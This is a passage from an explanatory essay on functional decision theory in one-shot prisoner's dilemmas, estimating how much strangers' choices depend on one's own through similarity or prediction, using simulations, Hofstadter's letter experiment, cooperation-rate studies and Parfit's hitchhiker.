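The most common mistake in applying these formulas is to use the probability that the human cooperates as the probability of a match. The human in the earlier example cooperates 90% of the time whatever Ana's procedure outputs, so he matches her 90% of the time if she cooperates and 10% of the time if she defects. The average of the two is 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.75, and d is 0, so FDT still recommends defecting. Comparing 0.9 with the threshold would wrongly suggest that she should cooperate.

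Lewis's definition of reliability avoids this mistake. He averages two conditional degrees of belief, one for each choice the agent could make, so a replica that always does the same thing scores no better than chance.

The table below shows how little the human's general friendliness matters.

| Human opponent | Cooperates if Ana's output is "cooperate" | Cooperates if it is "defect" | d | Ana gets by cooperating | Ana gets by defecting | FDT's advice |
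|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 100% | 0% | 1 | 7 | 4 | Cooperate |
| Matches her 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 5.8 | 5.2 | Cooperate |
| Suspicious but responsive | 60% | 0% | 0.6 | 4.6 | 4 | Cooperate |
| Friendly and somewhat responsive | 90% | 50% | 0.4 | 6.4 | 7 | Defect |
| Friendly whatever she does | 90% | 90% | 0 | 6.4 | 9.4 | Defect |

Ana would rather meet the friendly opponents, because she gets more from them whichever choice she makes. But FDT recommends cooperating with the suspicious ones, because their cooperation depends more on hers.

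Percentages like these can describe Ana's uncertainty about what kind of opponent she is facing. Suppose there is a 40% chance that her opponent is like Ben, who reasons as she does, and a 60% chance that her opponent is like Clara, who cooperates with everyone by rule. If Ana cooperates, either kind of opponent cooperates and she gets 7. If she defects, she gets 4 against someone like Ben and 10 against someone like Clara, an average of 7.6. FDT therefore recommends defecting, even though she is certain that cooperation would be returned. Now suppose there is a 60% chance of someone like Ben and a 40% chance of someone who always defects, which is the suspicious opponent in the table. Here she should cooperate. In both cases d is the probability that her opponent is like Ben, so she should cooperate if that probability is above one half.

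Topper included unconditional cooperators in a simulation partly to show that FDT does not recommend cooperating with everyone who cooperates. The population begins with equal numbers of agents who always defect, agents who always cooperate and agents who follow FDT. Before each one-shot game, both players receive a signal of the other's type, which is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent, so they defect when it indicates an unconditional cooperator. In the first generation they average 6.8 points a game, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the unconditional cooperators.

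The rule for d gives the same choice the FDT agents make. When the signal indicates FDT, it is right with probability 0.9, and an FDT opponent has a 0.9 chance of also receiving the correct signal. Topper assumes that FDT agents who receive the same signal make the same choice, so d is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and cooperating is better by 6 × 0.81 − 3 = 1.86 points.

It also explains Topper's results with a weaker signal. At an accuracy of 60% or less, the FDT agents never cooperated, while at about 65% they eventually took over the population. With equal numbers of the three types, an accuracy of 65% gives a d of only 0.42. But the unconditional cooperators earn the least and die out. Once the population is half FDT agents and half defectors, a signal of FDT is right 79% of the time, and d rises to 0.79 × 0.65 = 0.51. At 60% accuracy the same calculation gives 0.45, which is too low for cooperation.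 The dependence between FDT agents' choices is built into the simulation, so it shows what follows from a given d but not how large d is among people.

### Adding concern for the other player

So far, the payoffs have included whatever Ana feels about the other player. To see how concern and dependence combine, suppose instead that the table lists only what each player gets personally, and that Ana values each point the human gets at K points of her own. If K is 0, she is selfish, and if K is 1, she values his payoff as much as her own.

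Her choice affects the human's payoff in two ways. Her cooperation gives him 6. If it also makes him more likely to cooperate, he is more likely to pay the cost of 3. His expected payoff is 10 − 3a if her procedure outputs "cooperate" and 4 − 3b if it outputs "defect", a difference of 6 − 3d. Adding K times this to Ana's own gain gives the condition for cooperating:

6d − 3 + K(6 − 3d) > 0

If the human's choice is independent of hers, K must exceed 0.5. CDT then also recommends cooperating, since the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. If d is exactly 0.5, any concern is enough. Between these points, concern and dependence together can justify cooperating even when neither would alone. With K and d both at 0.3, for example, cooperating is better by 0.33 points.

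A simpler rule adds the two numbers and recommends cooperating if K + d is greater than 0.5. Dividing the exact condition by 6 shows how the two differ:

K + d − Kd/2 > 0.5

The simple sum includes what Ana's cooperation gives the human and what his gives her, but it omits what his cooperation costs him, which someone who cares about him should also count. Suppose K is 0.27 and d is 0.25. The sum is 0.52, which favours cooperating, but the exact figure is 0.486, which favours defecting. The error always favours cooperation, but it is small: the K that Ana needs is never more than about 0.04 above what the simple rule requires. Both rules still apply if part of d comes from the human trying to predict what Ana will do.

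### Larger groups

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to pay into a common pot, which the organiser multiplies and shares equally among everyone, including those who paid nothing. Suppose 1,000 people have $100 each and the organiser doubles the pot. If Ana pays in her $100, it becomes $200 and she gets back 20 cents of it, so contributing costs her $99.80. Each person ends up with $100 if nobody pays in and $200 if everybody does.

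Each other person who contributes gives Ana 20 cents. To recover her $99.80, she needs 499 of the other 999 people, just under half, to contribute because her procedure outputs "contribute" and to not contribute otherwise. With 500, she comes out ahead. If the dependence is partial, the average d across the 999 must exceed 499/999 for her to come out ahead. As in the two-player game, she gains nothing from contributing merely because many others will contribute anyway.

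Making the group larger hardly changes this requirement, because it also divides each contribution into smaller shares. The requirement depends mainly on the multiplier. If the organiser multiplied the pot by ten, Ana would need just under a tenth of the others to depend on her choice.

Having more people involved helps much more when the benefit from each cooperator does not shrink as the group grows. Suppose each of 1,000 people could give Ana 6 points by cooperating, and each person's choice had a d of only 0.001. Her cooperation would bring about one extra cooperator on average, so she would gain 6 points and give up 3. In general, she multiplies each person's d by what that person's cooperation is worth to her, adds up the results and compares the total with what she gives up by cooperating.

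### Voting

In Yudkowsky and Soares's ten-voter case, nobody gets the $1,000,000 unless all ten pay $1,000 to vote. An agent who votes alone loses $1,000 for nothing, and an agent who stays home when the other nine vote saves $1,000 but loses $1,000,000. "All vote" and "none vote" are therefore both Nash equilibria, so the case differs in structure from the public goods game it resembles.

Unlike cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, voting here is not a dominated choice, so Ana can have reason to vote even if the other nine people's votes don't depend on hers. She gets the million only if all ten vote, so she should vote if the probability that the others all do, given that she does, is greater than 0.001. It doesn't matter whether they would have voted without her. If all nine are like Clara, who votes as a matter of principle, Ana has an excellent reason to vote, even though facing Clara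 in a prisoner's dilemma would give her a reason to defect.

CDT agents also vote if they expect the others to, but CDT does not determine which equilibrium they should expect. If each expects the others to stay at home, each is right to stay at home. A group of FDT agents who know that they reason alike can rule this out, because each compares everyone voting, which pays $999,000 after the cost, with nobody voting, which pays nothing. Dependence here selects the better of two stable outcomes, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it has to support an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium.

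Topper extends the argument to ordinary elections, where a single vote almost never decides the result. When an FDT agent imagines staying home, she also imagines that similar voters are more likely to do the same. Topper concludes that people who want like-minded people to vote have a good reason to vote themselves.

This inference assumes that the people whose turnout depends on hers mostly share her politics. But supporters of every party reason in much the same way about whether voting is worth the trouble. Suppose 10,000 people's turnout depends on hers, of whom 5,200 support her candidate and 4,800 support the opponent. Her decision then shifts the margin by about 400 votes. That may still be enough to justify a trip to the polling station, but if the 10,000 lean the other way, their dependence on her decision is a reason to stay at home.

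### Many weak connections in a large universe

A human stranger's d may be far too small to justify cooperating in a single game. Some writers argue that cooperation could still be right because many other people elsewhere face similar decisions. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld starts from what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter calls superrationality, the idea that similar players should cooperate because doing so makes it more likely that the other cooperates. Oesterheld combines this with the idea that we probably live in a very large universe or a multiverse, which would contain many civilisations with members who reason somewhat as we do.

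The arithmetic is the same as for groups. Suppose a million people in distant places each play the running game against someone else, and each person's choice depends on Ana's with a d of 0.001. If her procedure outputs "cooperate", about 1,000 more of them cooperate than if it outputs "defect". Those 1,000 people lose 3,000 points in total and their opponents gain 6,000, for a net gain of 3,000 points. Ana loses at most 3 points in her own game, so she should cooperate if she values a point for a distant person at more than a thousandth of one of her own.

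Adding up the connections changes the answer only if she cares what happens far away, and Oesterheld makes the argument conditional on this. None of the 6,000 points goes to her, and cooperation by people in other galaxies doesn't make the stranger in front of her any more likely to cooperate.

It also matters whom she cares about. The people whose choices depend on hers are those who think like her. Each time one of them cooperates, that person loses 3 and the opponent, who may be nothing like her, gains 6. Cooperating therefore makes sense only if she cares about the opponents more than half as much as she cares about the people who think like her. Someone who cares equally about everyone easily meets this condition, but someone who cares mainly about people like herself may not.

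A person might care about something other than welfare, such as whether great works of art exist, wherever they are. By Oesterheld's argument, if she takes the values of distant civilisations into account in her actions, they are more likely to take hers into account in theirs, and more of the art she values will exist. She gains from this only if she values art that she will never see.

A d of 0.001 can describe different states of knowledge. Each distant person might separately have one chance in a thousand of sharing Ana's procedure, in which case she can be almost certain that roughly 1,000 of the million do. Or she might give one chance in a thousand to a general theory on which all their choices depend on hers. The expected number is still 1,000, but there is a 99.9% chance that none of their choices depend on hers, and the case for cooperating rests on a small probability of a very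 large effect.

For an FDT agent, most of these connections may also be zero rather than weak. The explainer *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* moves from exact copies to near-copies, starting with one who differs only in shoe colour. That step is easy because shoe colour plays no part in the decision, but a member of a distant civilisation would differ in ways that do affect it. On the strict reading of FDT, even a slight difference in reasoning makes a different function, so a million such people would add nothing to the total. Others might reason much as Ana does but reach the opposite conclusion, which would give them a negative d. She would have to subtract them, and she cannot tell how many there are.

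## Estimating the dependence from how people choose

Ana can calculate from the payoffs how large d must be, but not how large it is for an ordinary stranger. No known experiment can measure d directly, so she has to infer it from what people do in one-shot dilemmas and the reasons they give.

A high cooperation rate is weak evidence that others reason as Ana does, because people who cooperate by rule, like Clara, raise the rate as much as people who share Ana's reasoning, like Ben. Experiments on beliefs can show whether players expect others to choose as they do, but those expectations can be wrong. Ana needs evidence that people's choices vary together because they follow the same reasoning.

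### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

Douglas Hofstadter looked for this kind of reasoning among people he knew. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints a letter he sent to twenty friends, asking each to reply with "C" for cooperate or "D" for defect. The reply counted as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter told the players to try to win as much money as possible for themselves and not to consult anyone.

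Hofstadter thought they should all cooperate. If reasoning alone settles the question, everyone who reasons correctly reaches the same answer, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Rational players therefore either all cooperate and get $57 each, or all defect and get $19 each, and they prefer $57. For this argument to work, the players must be rational, count on one another to be rational, count on the others to count on this, and so on. Hofstadter calls such players *superrational*.

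He expected a majority to cooperate. Instead, fourteen defected and got $43 each, while six cooperated and got $15 each.

The reasons they gave are more informative than the totals. Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate, but he defected because he decided that his choice would not affect the others' and that he could treat theirs as fixed. Robert Axelrod, known for showing how well cooperation does in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single game. Among the cooperators, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person swindled into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than the person who sold it. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan flipped a coin. None of these three would have chosen differently if Hofstadter's argument had favoured defection. Hofstadter concluded that nearly everyone had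 missed the critical step in his argument.

Scott Buresh came closer. He assumed that everyone went through the same mental process as he did, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. He used his own mind as a sample of other people's but treated his final decision as separate from theirs.

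Hofstadter's argument also mixes two kinds of similarity. Besides the schoolchildren, he describes two counties, one in New Hampshire and one in California, whose elections have similar results because similar pressures act on their voters. An EDT agent could use either comparison, but an FDT agent can use only the schoolchildren, whose answers match because they do the same calculation.

Suppose some of the twenty players share Ana's superrational reasoning and the rest defect whatever happens. Cooperating then earns those who share it more than defecting only if there are at least eight of them, including Ana. Eight cooperators get $21 each, compared with $19 each if everyone defects, while seven cooperators get only $18 each. In the actual game, six people cooperated and got $15 each. Even if all six had followed Hofstadter's argument, each would have received $4 more if the argument had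 led them all to defect.

Doubt about the others can also stop a large enough group from cooperating. Hofstadter illustrates this with a game invented by his friend Bob Wolf, in which each of twenty people can press a button for a guaranteed $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player who suspects that one person might waver realises that everyone else may suspect the same, so pressing seems much more likely and holding back much riskier. Wolf said he would press the button even if the other players were all logicians. Someone who doubts that Hofstadter's group contains seven other superrational players likewise has a reason to defect, as does anyone else who shares that doubt.

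Hofstadter's letter was an imperfect test of the theory. He told the players that they were all about equally bright but did not ask them to rely on reasoning alone, and he later wished he had included a paragraph asking them to. His friends might have cooperated more if they had expected superrationality from one another, but Ana's problem is that strangers do not usually expect it either.

### How often strangers cooperate

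Larger experiments better show how often people cooperate. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), 348 people each made a single choice, paired with an anonymous partner from the same room. A lone defector got $7, a lone cooperator $1 and two defectors $2 each. The payoff for mutual cooperation varied between sessions. The middle column below gives the result of the threshold formula for each version.

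| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Match probability needed | People who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0.86 | 23% |
| $4 | 0.75 | 34% |
| $5 | 0.67 | 51% |
| $6 | 0.60 | 60% |

The $4 version has the same threshold as the payoffs that Ana faces.

Cooperation rates vary widely between experiments. In David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of 37 studies, some of which let the players talk to each other, they ranged from 5% to 96.9% and averaged 47.4%. They do not seem to be falling over time. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years* reports a later meta-analysis of more than 63,000 American participants between 1956 and 2017, which found a slight increase. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a steeper increase across 254 Chinese studies from 1999 to 2019, with 29,249 participants. The two later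 meta-analyses cover social dilemmas in general, not just the prisoner's dilemma.

Researchers disagree about which payoffs most affect cooperation. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, combined 96 prisoner's dilemma studies and found that risk best explained the differences between one-shot games. Risk is the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating against a defector. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed the same data and found that the effect of risk was no longer significant when they kept only true prisoner's dilemmas in which mutual cooperation gives the highest combined earnings. In their own three experiments, with 1,993 participants, the most robust finding was that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays much better than mutual defection.

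Many motives would produce that pattern. Charness and colleagues list concern for the other player, a wish to return kindness, and habits that people bring from repeated dealings, where higher gains make cooperation easier to sustain. The payoffs in these experiments are sums of money, so a participant who cares enough about the other player may not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Cooperation rates do put a limit on d. Suppose Ana's reasoning leads her to cooperate. Everyone whose choice follows hers then cooperates too, so d cannot be higher than the rate at which people like her opponent cooperate. With her payoffs, d must exceed 0.5 for cooperation to be the better choice, so more than half of all strangers must cooperate for the same reason she does. The 34% rate in the game with the same threshold is well below half, and Sally's average is also below half, though closer to it. In some experiments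 well over half cooperate, but Ana would still need to know how many of them do so for her reason.

### Perceived similarity

The psychologist Ilan Fischer's theory of *subjective expected relative similarity* explains why people cooperate, and it resembles the calculation of a match probability. In this theory, a player estimates how likely the other player is to make the same choice, and cooperates if this probability exceeds the threshold set by the payoffs. Fischer intended the theory both as advice to players and as a prediction of what they do.

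One experiment with 215 undergraduates varied both the threshold and how similar the players thought they were. Among players led to see their opponent as similar, 59% cooperated when the threshold was 0.63 and 34% when it was 0.8. Among those led to see their opponent as different, the figures were 33% and 25%. Perceived similarity and a lower threshold both increased cooperation, as the theory predicts.

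A later experiment let 504 students form their own impressions of how similarly a partner thought. They sat in pairs and guessed whether each of twelve sequences of symbols recorded a basketball player's shots or coin tosses, and they saw each other's answers to six. Each pair then separated and played one of eight games, two of which were prisoner's dilemmas. Among the 140 students who played these two, 73.6% cooperated in the game with a threshold of 0.61 and 43.5% in the game with a threshold of 0.83. Of the students who rated their partner's thinking as similar to their own, 64.5% cooperated, compared with 46.8% of the rest.

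The students gave these ratings after choosing but before learning what their partner had done. Someone who has just cooperated may want to believe that the other person thinks the same way, so the choice could have influenced the rating. The effect of the payoffs is also hard to interpret because of the K-index, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport developed in the 1960s. K is R − P, the gain from mutual cooperation, divided by T − S, the range of the payoffs. Fischer's threshold equals 1/(1 + K), so evidence that cooperation rises with K supports his theory and Rapoport's index equally. Gächter and colleagues also point to several studies in which games with the same K, and therefore the same threshold, had different cooperation rates. Something besides the threshold must affect people's choices, unless perceived similarity happened to differ between those games.

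The theory also concerns what players believe about their similarity, whether or not they are right. Choices can match often without any dependence. If 73.6% of players cooperate and each chooses independently, two of them make the same choice 0.736² + 0.264² = 61% of the time. This is also the threshold for p in the game where 73.6% cooperated, so someone who used the overall frequency of matches as p would think cooperating was about as good as defecting, even though d was zero.

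### Projecting one's own choice onto others

After their players had chosen, Charness and colleagues asked them to guess what percentage of people had cooperated, and paid $3 for a guess within five points. Cooperators expected more cooperation than defectors did, a pattern that psychologists call projection. A player may cooperate because she expects others to, or her own choice to cooperate may lead her to expect it of others. Charness and colleagues think both happen, and cite earlier work supporting each explanation.

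People do not simply project their own thinking onto everyone else. Another 199 people guessed the cooperation rate without playing, then guessed the average guess of the others in their session, and the two answers differed significantly. Players with higher cognitive skills cooperated more, even though they expected less cooperation from others. They might have been thinking of the few people who reason as they do, as Hofstadter hoped, but they might also have cared more about the total payoff.

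It can be reasonable to treat one's own choice as evidence about others. Suppose Ana knows nothing about how often strangers cooperate and considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. If she counts her own choice as a sample of one, her estimate of the rate becomes two thirds if she cooperates and one third if she defects. That difference of one third is not enough to make cooperating worthwhile, even for an EDT agent. If she has already seen 34 of 100 strangers cooperate, her own choice changes the estimate by only about 0.01. An FDT agent would ignore even this difference, because she would only be learning about the rate, not raising it.

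In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) studied whether people in a prisoner's dilemma behave as if their choices could affect the other player's. Players cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know the other's move. Oddly, many people who would defect in either case cooperated when they did not know which case they were in.

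Kindness does not explain the difference, because someone who wanted to be kind, or to repay kindness, would have an even better reason to cooperate after learning that the other player had done so. Some of the players may have reasoned like Ben, who cooperates because he and Ana face the same problem and will reach the same answer. Once he knows her move, they no longer face the same problem, so he would no longer cooperate.

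Shafir and Tversky offer a different explanation, that people often fail to think through each possibility when they are uncertain. They also discuss *quasi-magical thinking*, in which people act as though they could influence something already settled, without quite believing that they can. The economist Arad describes an earlier experiment by Quattrone and Tversky in which participants in a medical test chose actions that were signs of a strong heart but could not affect their health. As with the smoking lesion, FDT would not recommend an action merely because it was a good sign. If people cooperate for the same reason those participants tried to look healthy, their cooperation is not evidence that they reason as an FDT agent does.

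### When shared motives explain the match

Even if experimenters found that partners chose alike much more often than expected by chance, the partners' motives might explain it. Suppose 200 pairs of colleagues play the game with Ana's payoffs. In half the pairs both people are generous, and in the other half both are wary, because each workplace attracts people of one kind. Generous people cooperate 90% of the time and wary people 10% of the time. Whether someone departs from type depends on a passing mood unrelated to their partner's.

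| | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 generous pairs** | 81 | 18 | 1 |
| **100 wary pairs** | 1 | 18 | 81 |
| **All 200 pairs** | 82 | 36 | 82 |

Across all the pairs, 82% of cooperators have a partner who cooperates, compared with 18% of defectors. The difference of 0.64 looks more than large enough to favor cooperation. An EDT agent who knew only these totals would expect 5.92 from cooperating and 5.08 from defecting, and so would cooperate.

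Now suppose Ana is one of the colleagues and knows that she is generous. Her partner is therefore generous too, and cooperates 90% of the time. Among generous people, cooperators and defectors have cooperative partners equally often, so her choice gives her no further evidence about what he will do. She expects 6.4 from cooperating and 9.4 from defecting. If she knew she was wary, she would expect 1.6 and 4.6. Either way, EDT recommends defecting, because her knowledge of her own motives has *screened off* the correlation between her choice and his.

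Philosophers call this argument the *tickle defence*, after the craving, or "tickle", that the smoker notices in Eells's reply to the smoking lesion.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that most supposed everyday examples of Newcomb's problem are of this kind. Soares had argued that such problems are common because people reveal how they make decisions and others respond. In one of his examples, a job candidate's demeanour affects both how boldly she acts and how much the interviewer likes her. DiGiovanni replies that if she resolves beforehand to be bold, the resolution causes her to look confident, so CDT can also recommend making it. If she has made no such resolution and notices that she is shy, deciding to act boldly because bold people make good impressions does not change the impression she has already made. She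 has to consider how boldness correlates with good impressions among people who act boldly for that reason, not among bold people in general.

The same applies to a dilemma with a stranger. Generous people may tend to meet other generous people, but Ana cannot make her partner generous by cooperating. An FDT agent would reach this conclusion without the tickle defence, as in the smoking lesion. DiGiovanni's argument mainly gives her a reason to be careful about inferring dependence from matching choices, since much of the matching could come from motives that neither choice affects.

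DiGiovanni also argues that sharing a decision theory does not mean sharing a decision procedure. The argument concerns advanced AI systems bargaining with each other, but it applies at least as well to two people who have read about FDT. They might model the game differently, notice different things about each other, or take different shortcuts when the full calculation is too hard. Each of these differences makes one person's choice less likely to follow the other's.

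### When people do not know what they will decide

The tickle defence assumes that people know their own motives, but often they don't, and someone may discover how generous she is only by seeing what she does. If Ana is 80% sure that she is generous, cooperating would make her 97% sure, and defecting would leave her only 31% sure. The probability that her partner cooperates would be 88% if she cooperates and 35% if she defects, a difference of 0.53, so EDT still recommends cooperating. If she starts out 90% sure, the difference falls to 0.39 and EDT recommends defecting. The recommendation changes at about 83%. DiGiovanni accepts that introspection is imperfect, but thinks the job candidate's is probably good enough to remove any effect that would matter.

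Uncertainty about motives strengthens the case for cooperation only under EDT. Ana might conclude from her own defection that her partner is probably wary, but he would have been just as wary if she had cooperated, so FDT still recommends that she defect.

Ana might instead know her motives but not where her reasoning will lead. Suppose she and her partner are working through the same argument and neither has finished. She cannot work out what the argument implies just from knowing that they are both generous, and her conclusion will be evidence about his. If the argument had led to a different conclusion, they would both have reached it, so this is the dependence that FDT requires. Once she has finished, she may be able to predict his choice without considering her own act, but the dependence remains. An experiment to detect this dependence would therefore have to compare people with the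 same motives without also controlling for their conclusions.

Ana can estimate how common such people would have to be. Suppose that a fraction s of strangers follow the same argument as she does, with a 10% chance of mistakenly doing the opposite, and that everyone else chooses independently. If the argument favours cooperation, 90% of the people who follow it cooperate, and if it favours defection, 10% of them do. The degree of dependence is then 0.8s. This exceeds 0.5 only if s is above 0.625, so nearly two thirds of strangers would have to reason as she does.

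Nothing in the experiments suggests that so many do. Hofstadter found almost nobody who did among twenty friends he had chosen for their intelligence. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, players who didn't know the other's move cooperated only 37% of the time, and some of those choices came from people who would have cooperated anyway or had not thought the game through. With Ana's payoffs, FDT therefore recommends that she defect against a stranger she knows nothing more about.

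The evidence is less decisive when the stakes are higher. In the million-dollar version of the game, d has to exceed only 0.001, so it would be enough if slightly more than one stranger in 800 reasoned as she does, provided that the rest choose independently. Experiments with a few hundred people, most of whom never explained their choices, cannot rule that out.

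## Allowing for a human who predicts you

A human's choice can also depend on Ana's even if he is nothing like her, if he accurately predicts what she will do and acts on that prediction. Suppose Emil has never heard of decision theory and reasons nothing like Ana, but has learned to read people from twenty years of bartending. He is a *conditional cooperator*, someone who cooperates only if he expects the other player to cooperate. If Ana's reasoning leads her to defect, Emil will probably predict this and defect too.

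Yudkowsky and Soares count the link between an agent and its predictor as subjunctive dependence, just like the link between twins. The predictor needs only some representation of the agent, such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and has to base the prediction on how that representation behaves. The agent then has, in effect, a "twin" inside the predictor's mind.

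Emil forms his expectation before Ana acts, so her act cannot cause it. A CDT agent therefore treats it as fixed and defects, unless she suspects she might be a simulation in somebody's prediction. An FDT agent asks what Emil would have expected if her procedure had given the other output.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example of this comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise but is good at telling when people are lying. If the driver leaves her behind, the agent loses the equivalent of $1,000,000.

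Once she reaches the city, CDT recommends not paying, because she is already safe and paying gains her nothing. EDT recommends the same, because she already knows she is safe, so learning that she has paid would tell her only that she is $1,000 poorer. But CDT and EDT agents can foresee this while they are still in the desert, so they cannot honestly promise to pay. The driver, who is right 99% of the time in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, almost always leaves them there.

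An FDT agent pays the driver. The formulas for CDT and EDT both contain the condition OBS = x, so agents who use them take it as given that they are safely in the city, whichever act they consider. FDT's formula has no such condition, so when an FDT agent supposes that her procedure outputs "refuse", she also supposes that the driver foresaw this and probably drove off without her.

Topper considers a driver who judges correctly only 70% of the time. The agent then compares two policies:

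- Paying: 0.7 × (−1,000) + 0.3 × (−1,000,000) = −300,700
- Refusing: 0.7 × (−1,000,000) + 0.3 × 0 = −700,000

An agent who would pay still has a 30% chance of dying, because the driver may take her for a liar, while an agent who would refuse has a 30% chance of a free ride. Paying is still better by almost 400,000, and would be better with any driver whose accuracy exceeded about 50.03%. The threshold is this low because the lift is worth a thousand times what it costs.

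Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves in advance to pay if they could. An FDT agent gets the same benefit without binding itself. Some defenders of CDT reply that there is nothing irrational about wanting to bind oneself beforehand and then refusing to pay if no binding was available.

The prisoner's dilemma is much less favourable to the agent than the desert case, where she pays only if she has already received the lift. If Ana cooperates with Emil, she gives up 3 points whether or not he cooperates, and his cooperation is worth only 6 points to her. She also cannot assume that Emil will act on his prediction, as the driver does.

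### How accurate the prediction has to be

Suppose that a share g of humans are conditional cooperators, and that each of them correctly foresees Ana's choice with probability a, whichever choice it is. The others pay no attention to what she will do, and a fraction u of them cooperate. The probability that a randomly chosen opponent cooperates is then:

- ga + (1 − g)u if her procedure outputs "cooperate"
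- g(1 − a) + (1 − g)u if it outputs "defect"

The part that contains u is the same in both lines, so it disappears when we subtract the second from the first. The degree of dependence is

d = g(2a − 1)

and with the running payoffs Ana should cooperate if this is greater than 0.5. If the conditional cooperators are right 90% of the time and make up 60% of the population, d is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and FDT recommends defecting. If they make up 70%, d is 0.56, and FDT recommends cooperating. The margins are thin: cooperating is worse by 0.12 points in the first case and better by 0.36 in the second.

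The accuracy that Ana needs from them rises quickly as they become rarer.

| Share who are conditional cooperators | Accuracy needed for cooperating to be better |
|---|---|
| 100% | above 0.75 |
| 80% | above 0.81 |
| 70% | above 0.86 |
| 60% | above 0.92 |
| 50% or less | no accuracy is enough |

Another player's accuracy in predicting Ana gives her no reason to cooperate unless it affects what that player does. Suppose her sister Fay can predict her perfectly but would never defect against family. Fay cooperates whatever she predicts, so d is 0 and FDT recommends defecting, as it did against Clara. A conditional cooperator who guesses at random gives Ana no reason to cooperate either, because 2a − 1 is then 0.

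Conditional cooperation may seem odd in this game, because the payoffs are meant to include everything a player cares about, and according to the table Emil would gain 3 by defecting against someone who was certain to cooperate. The table may be wrong about him. Perhaps he would feel bad enough about taking advantage of a cooperator to cancel the gain, in which case Ana is in a prisoner's dilemma and he is not. Or he may expect Ana to be more likely to cooperate if his choice follows hers. Each player's policy would then refer to the other's, and this circularity is easier to resolve for programs that can read each other's code than for two people. Ana's calculation is the same whatever Emil's motive is, because it uses only her own payoffs and his behaviour.

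Prediction can also make up for a shortage of people who reason as Ana does. If 20% of strangers share her reasoning and another 50% are conditional cooperators with an accuracy of 0.9, then d is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Neither group would be large enough alone. She must count each person only once, since someone who shares her reasoning doesn't become more dependent on its conclusion by also predicting her.

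### Whether prediction is just another kind of similarity

One might object that similarity and prediction are the same phenomenon, since in both cases the human is more likely to cooperate if Ana does. Someone who grew up among people who returned kindness may be kind to strangers out of habit, and that habit contains a prediction of sorts. Inherited temperament, rules of thumb, conscious reasoning and guesses about the other player all contribute to a person's decision, so it would be hard to separate similarity from prediction.

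The objection is correct about calculating Ana's payoff, because the formula uses only the total d. But the two mechanisms depend on different facts. Suppose Ana plays from behind a screen, under a false name. If Ben already knows that his opponent reasons as he does, the screen makes no difference to him. Emil, however, can now predict her only from his opinion of people in general, which would be the same whatever Ana's procedure yielded. Without the screen, Emil could predict Ana even if he were from another culture or species, provided that he understood her.

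Ana therefore needs different evidence for each mechanism. To find out whether strangers are like Ben, she had to look at the reasons people give for their choices. Whether they are like Emil depends on how well people predict what a particular stranger will do, and whether they act on that prediction.

### Topper's population of 10,000

Topper's simulation, which supplied an example of the rule for d, uses both mechanisms. Each of its 10,000 agents either follows FDT, always defects or always cooperates, and each gets a signal of the other player's type that is right 90% of the time. The figures below break down the first generation's average payoffs by opponent to show where the FDT agents' lead comes from. They follow from the game's payoffs, assuming a wrong signal is equally likely to indicate either of the other two types.

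| | Against FDT agents | Against unconditional cooperators | Against defectors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FDT agents** | 6.7 | 9.85 | 3.85 | 6.8 |
| **Defectors** | 4.3 | 10 | 4 | 6.1 |
| **Unconditional cooperators** | 1.3 | 7 | 1 | 3.1 |

The FDT agents do slightly worse than the defectors against both other types, because they occasionally mistake an opponent for another FDT agent and cooperate. They make up for this in games against FDT agents, where they earn 2.4 points more than the defectors do.

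Their success comes mainly from the dependence between agents' choices that Topper built into the simulation. Without it, an FDT agent who recognised another would have no more reason to cooperate than a CDT agent. The signal only lets an agent recognise somebody whose choice already depends on hers through similarity.

The signal in the simulation indicates which decision theory a player follows, but hardly any human follows one. The simulated defectors also do not try to pass as FDT agents, whereas a human who heard that FDT agents cooperate with one another could claim to be one. Anyone who believed such claims would cooperate unconditionally with people who had learned what to say, and a real FDT agent who noticed this would defect against the believer. Finally, Topper's agents identify the other player's type, but only the FDT agents adjust their choice to it, so the results do not show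 how Ana should treat someone like Emil, who thinks differently but can tell what she will do.

### How well people foresee a stranger's choice

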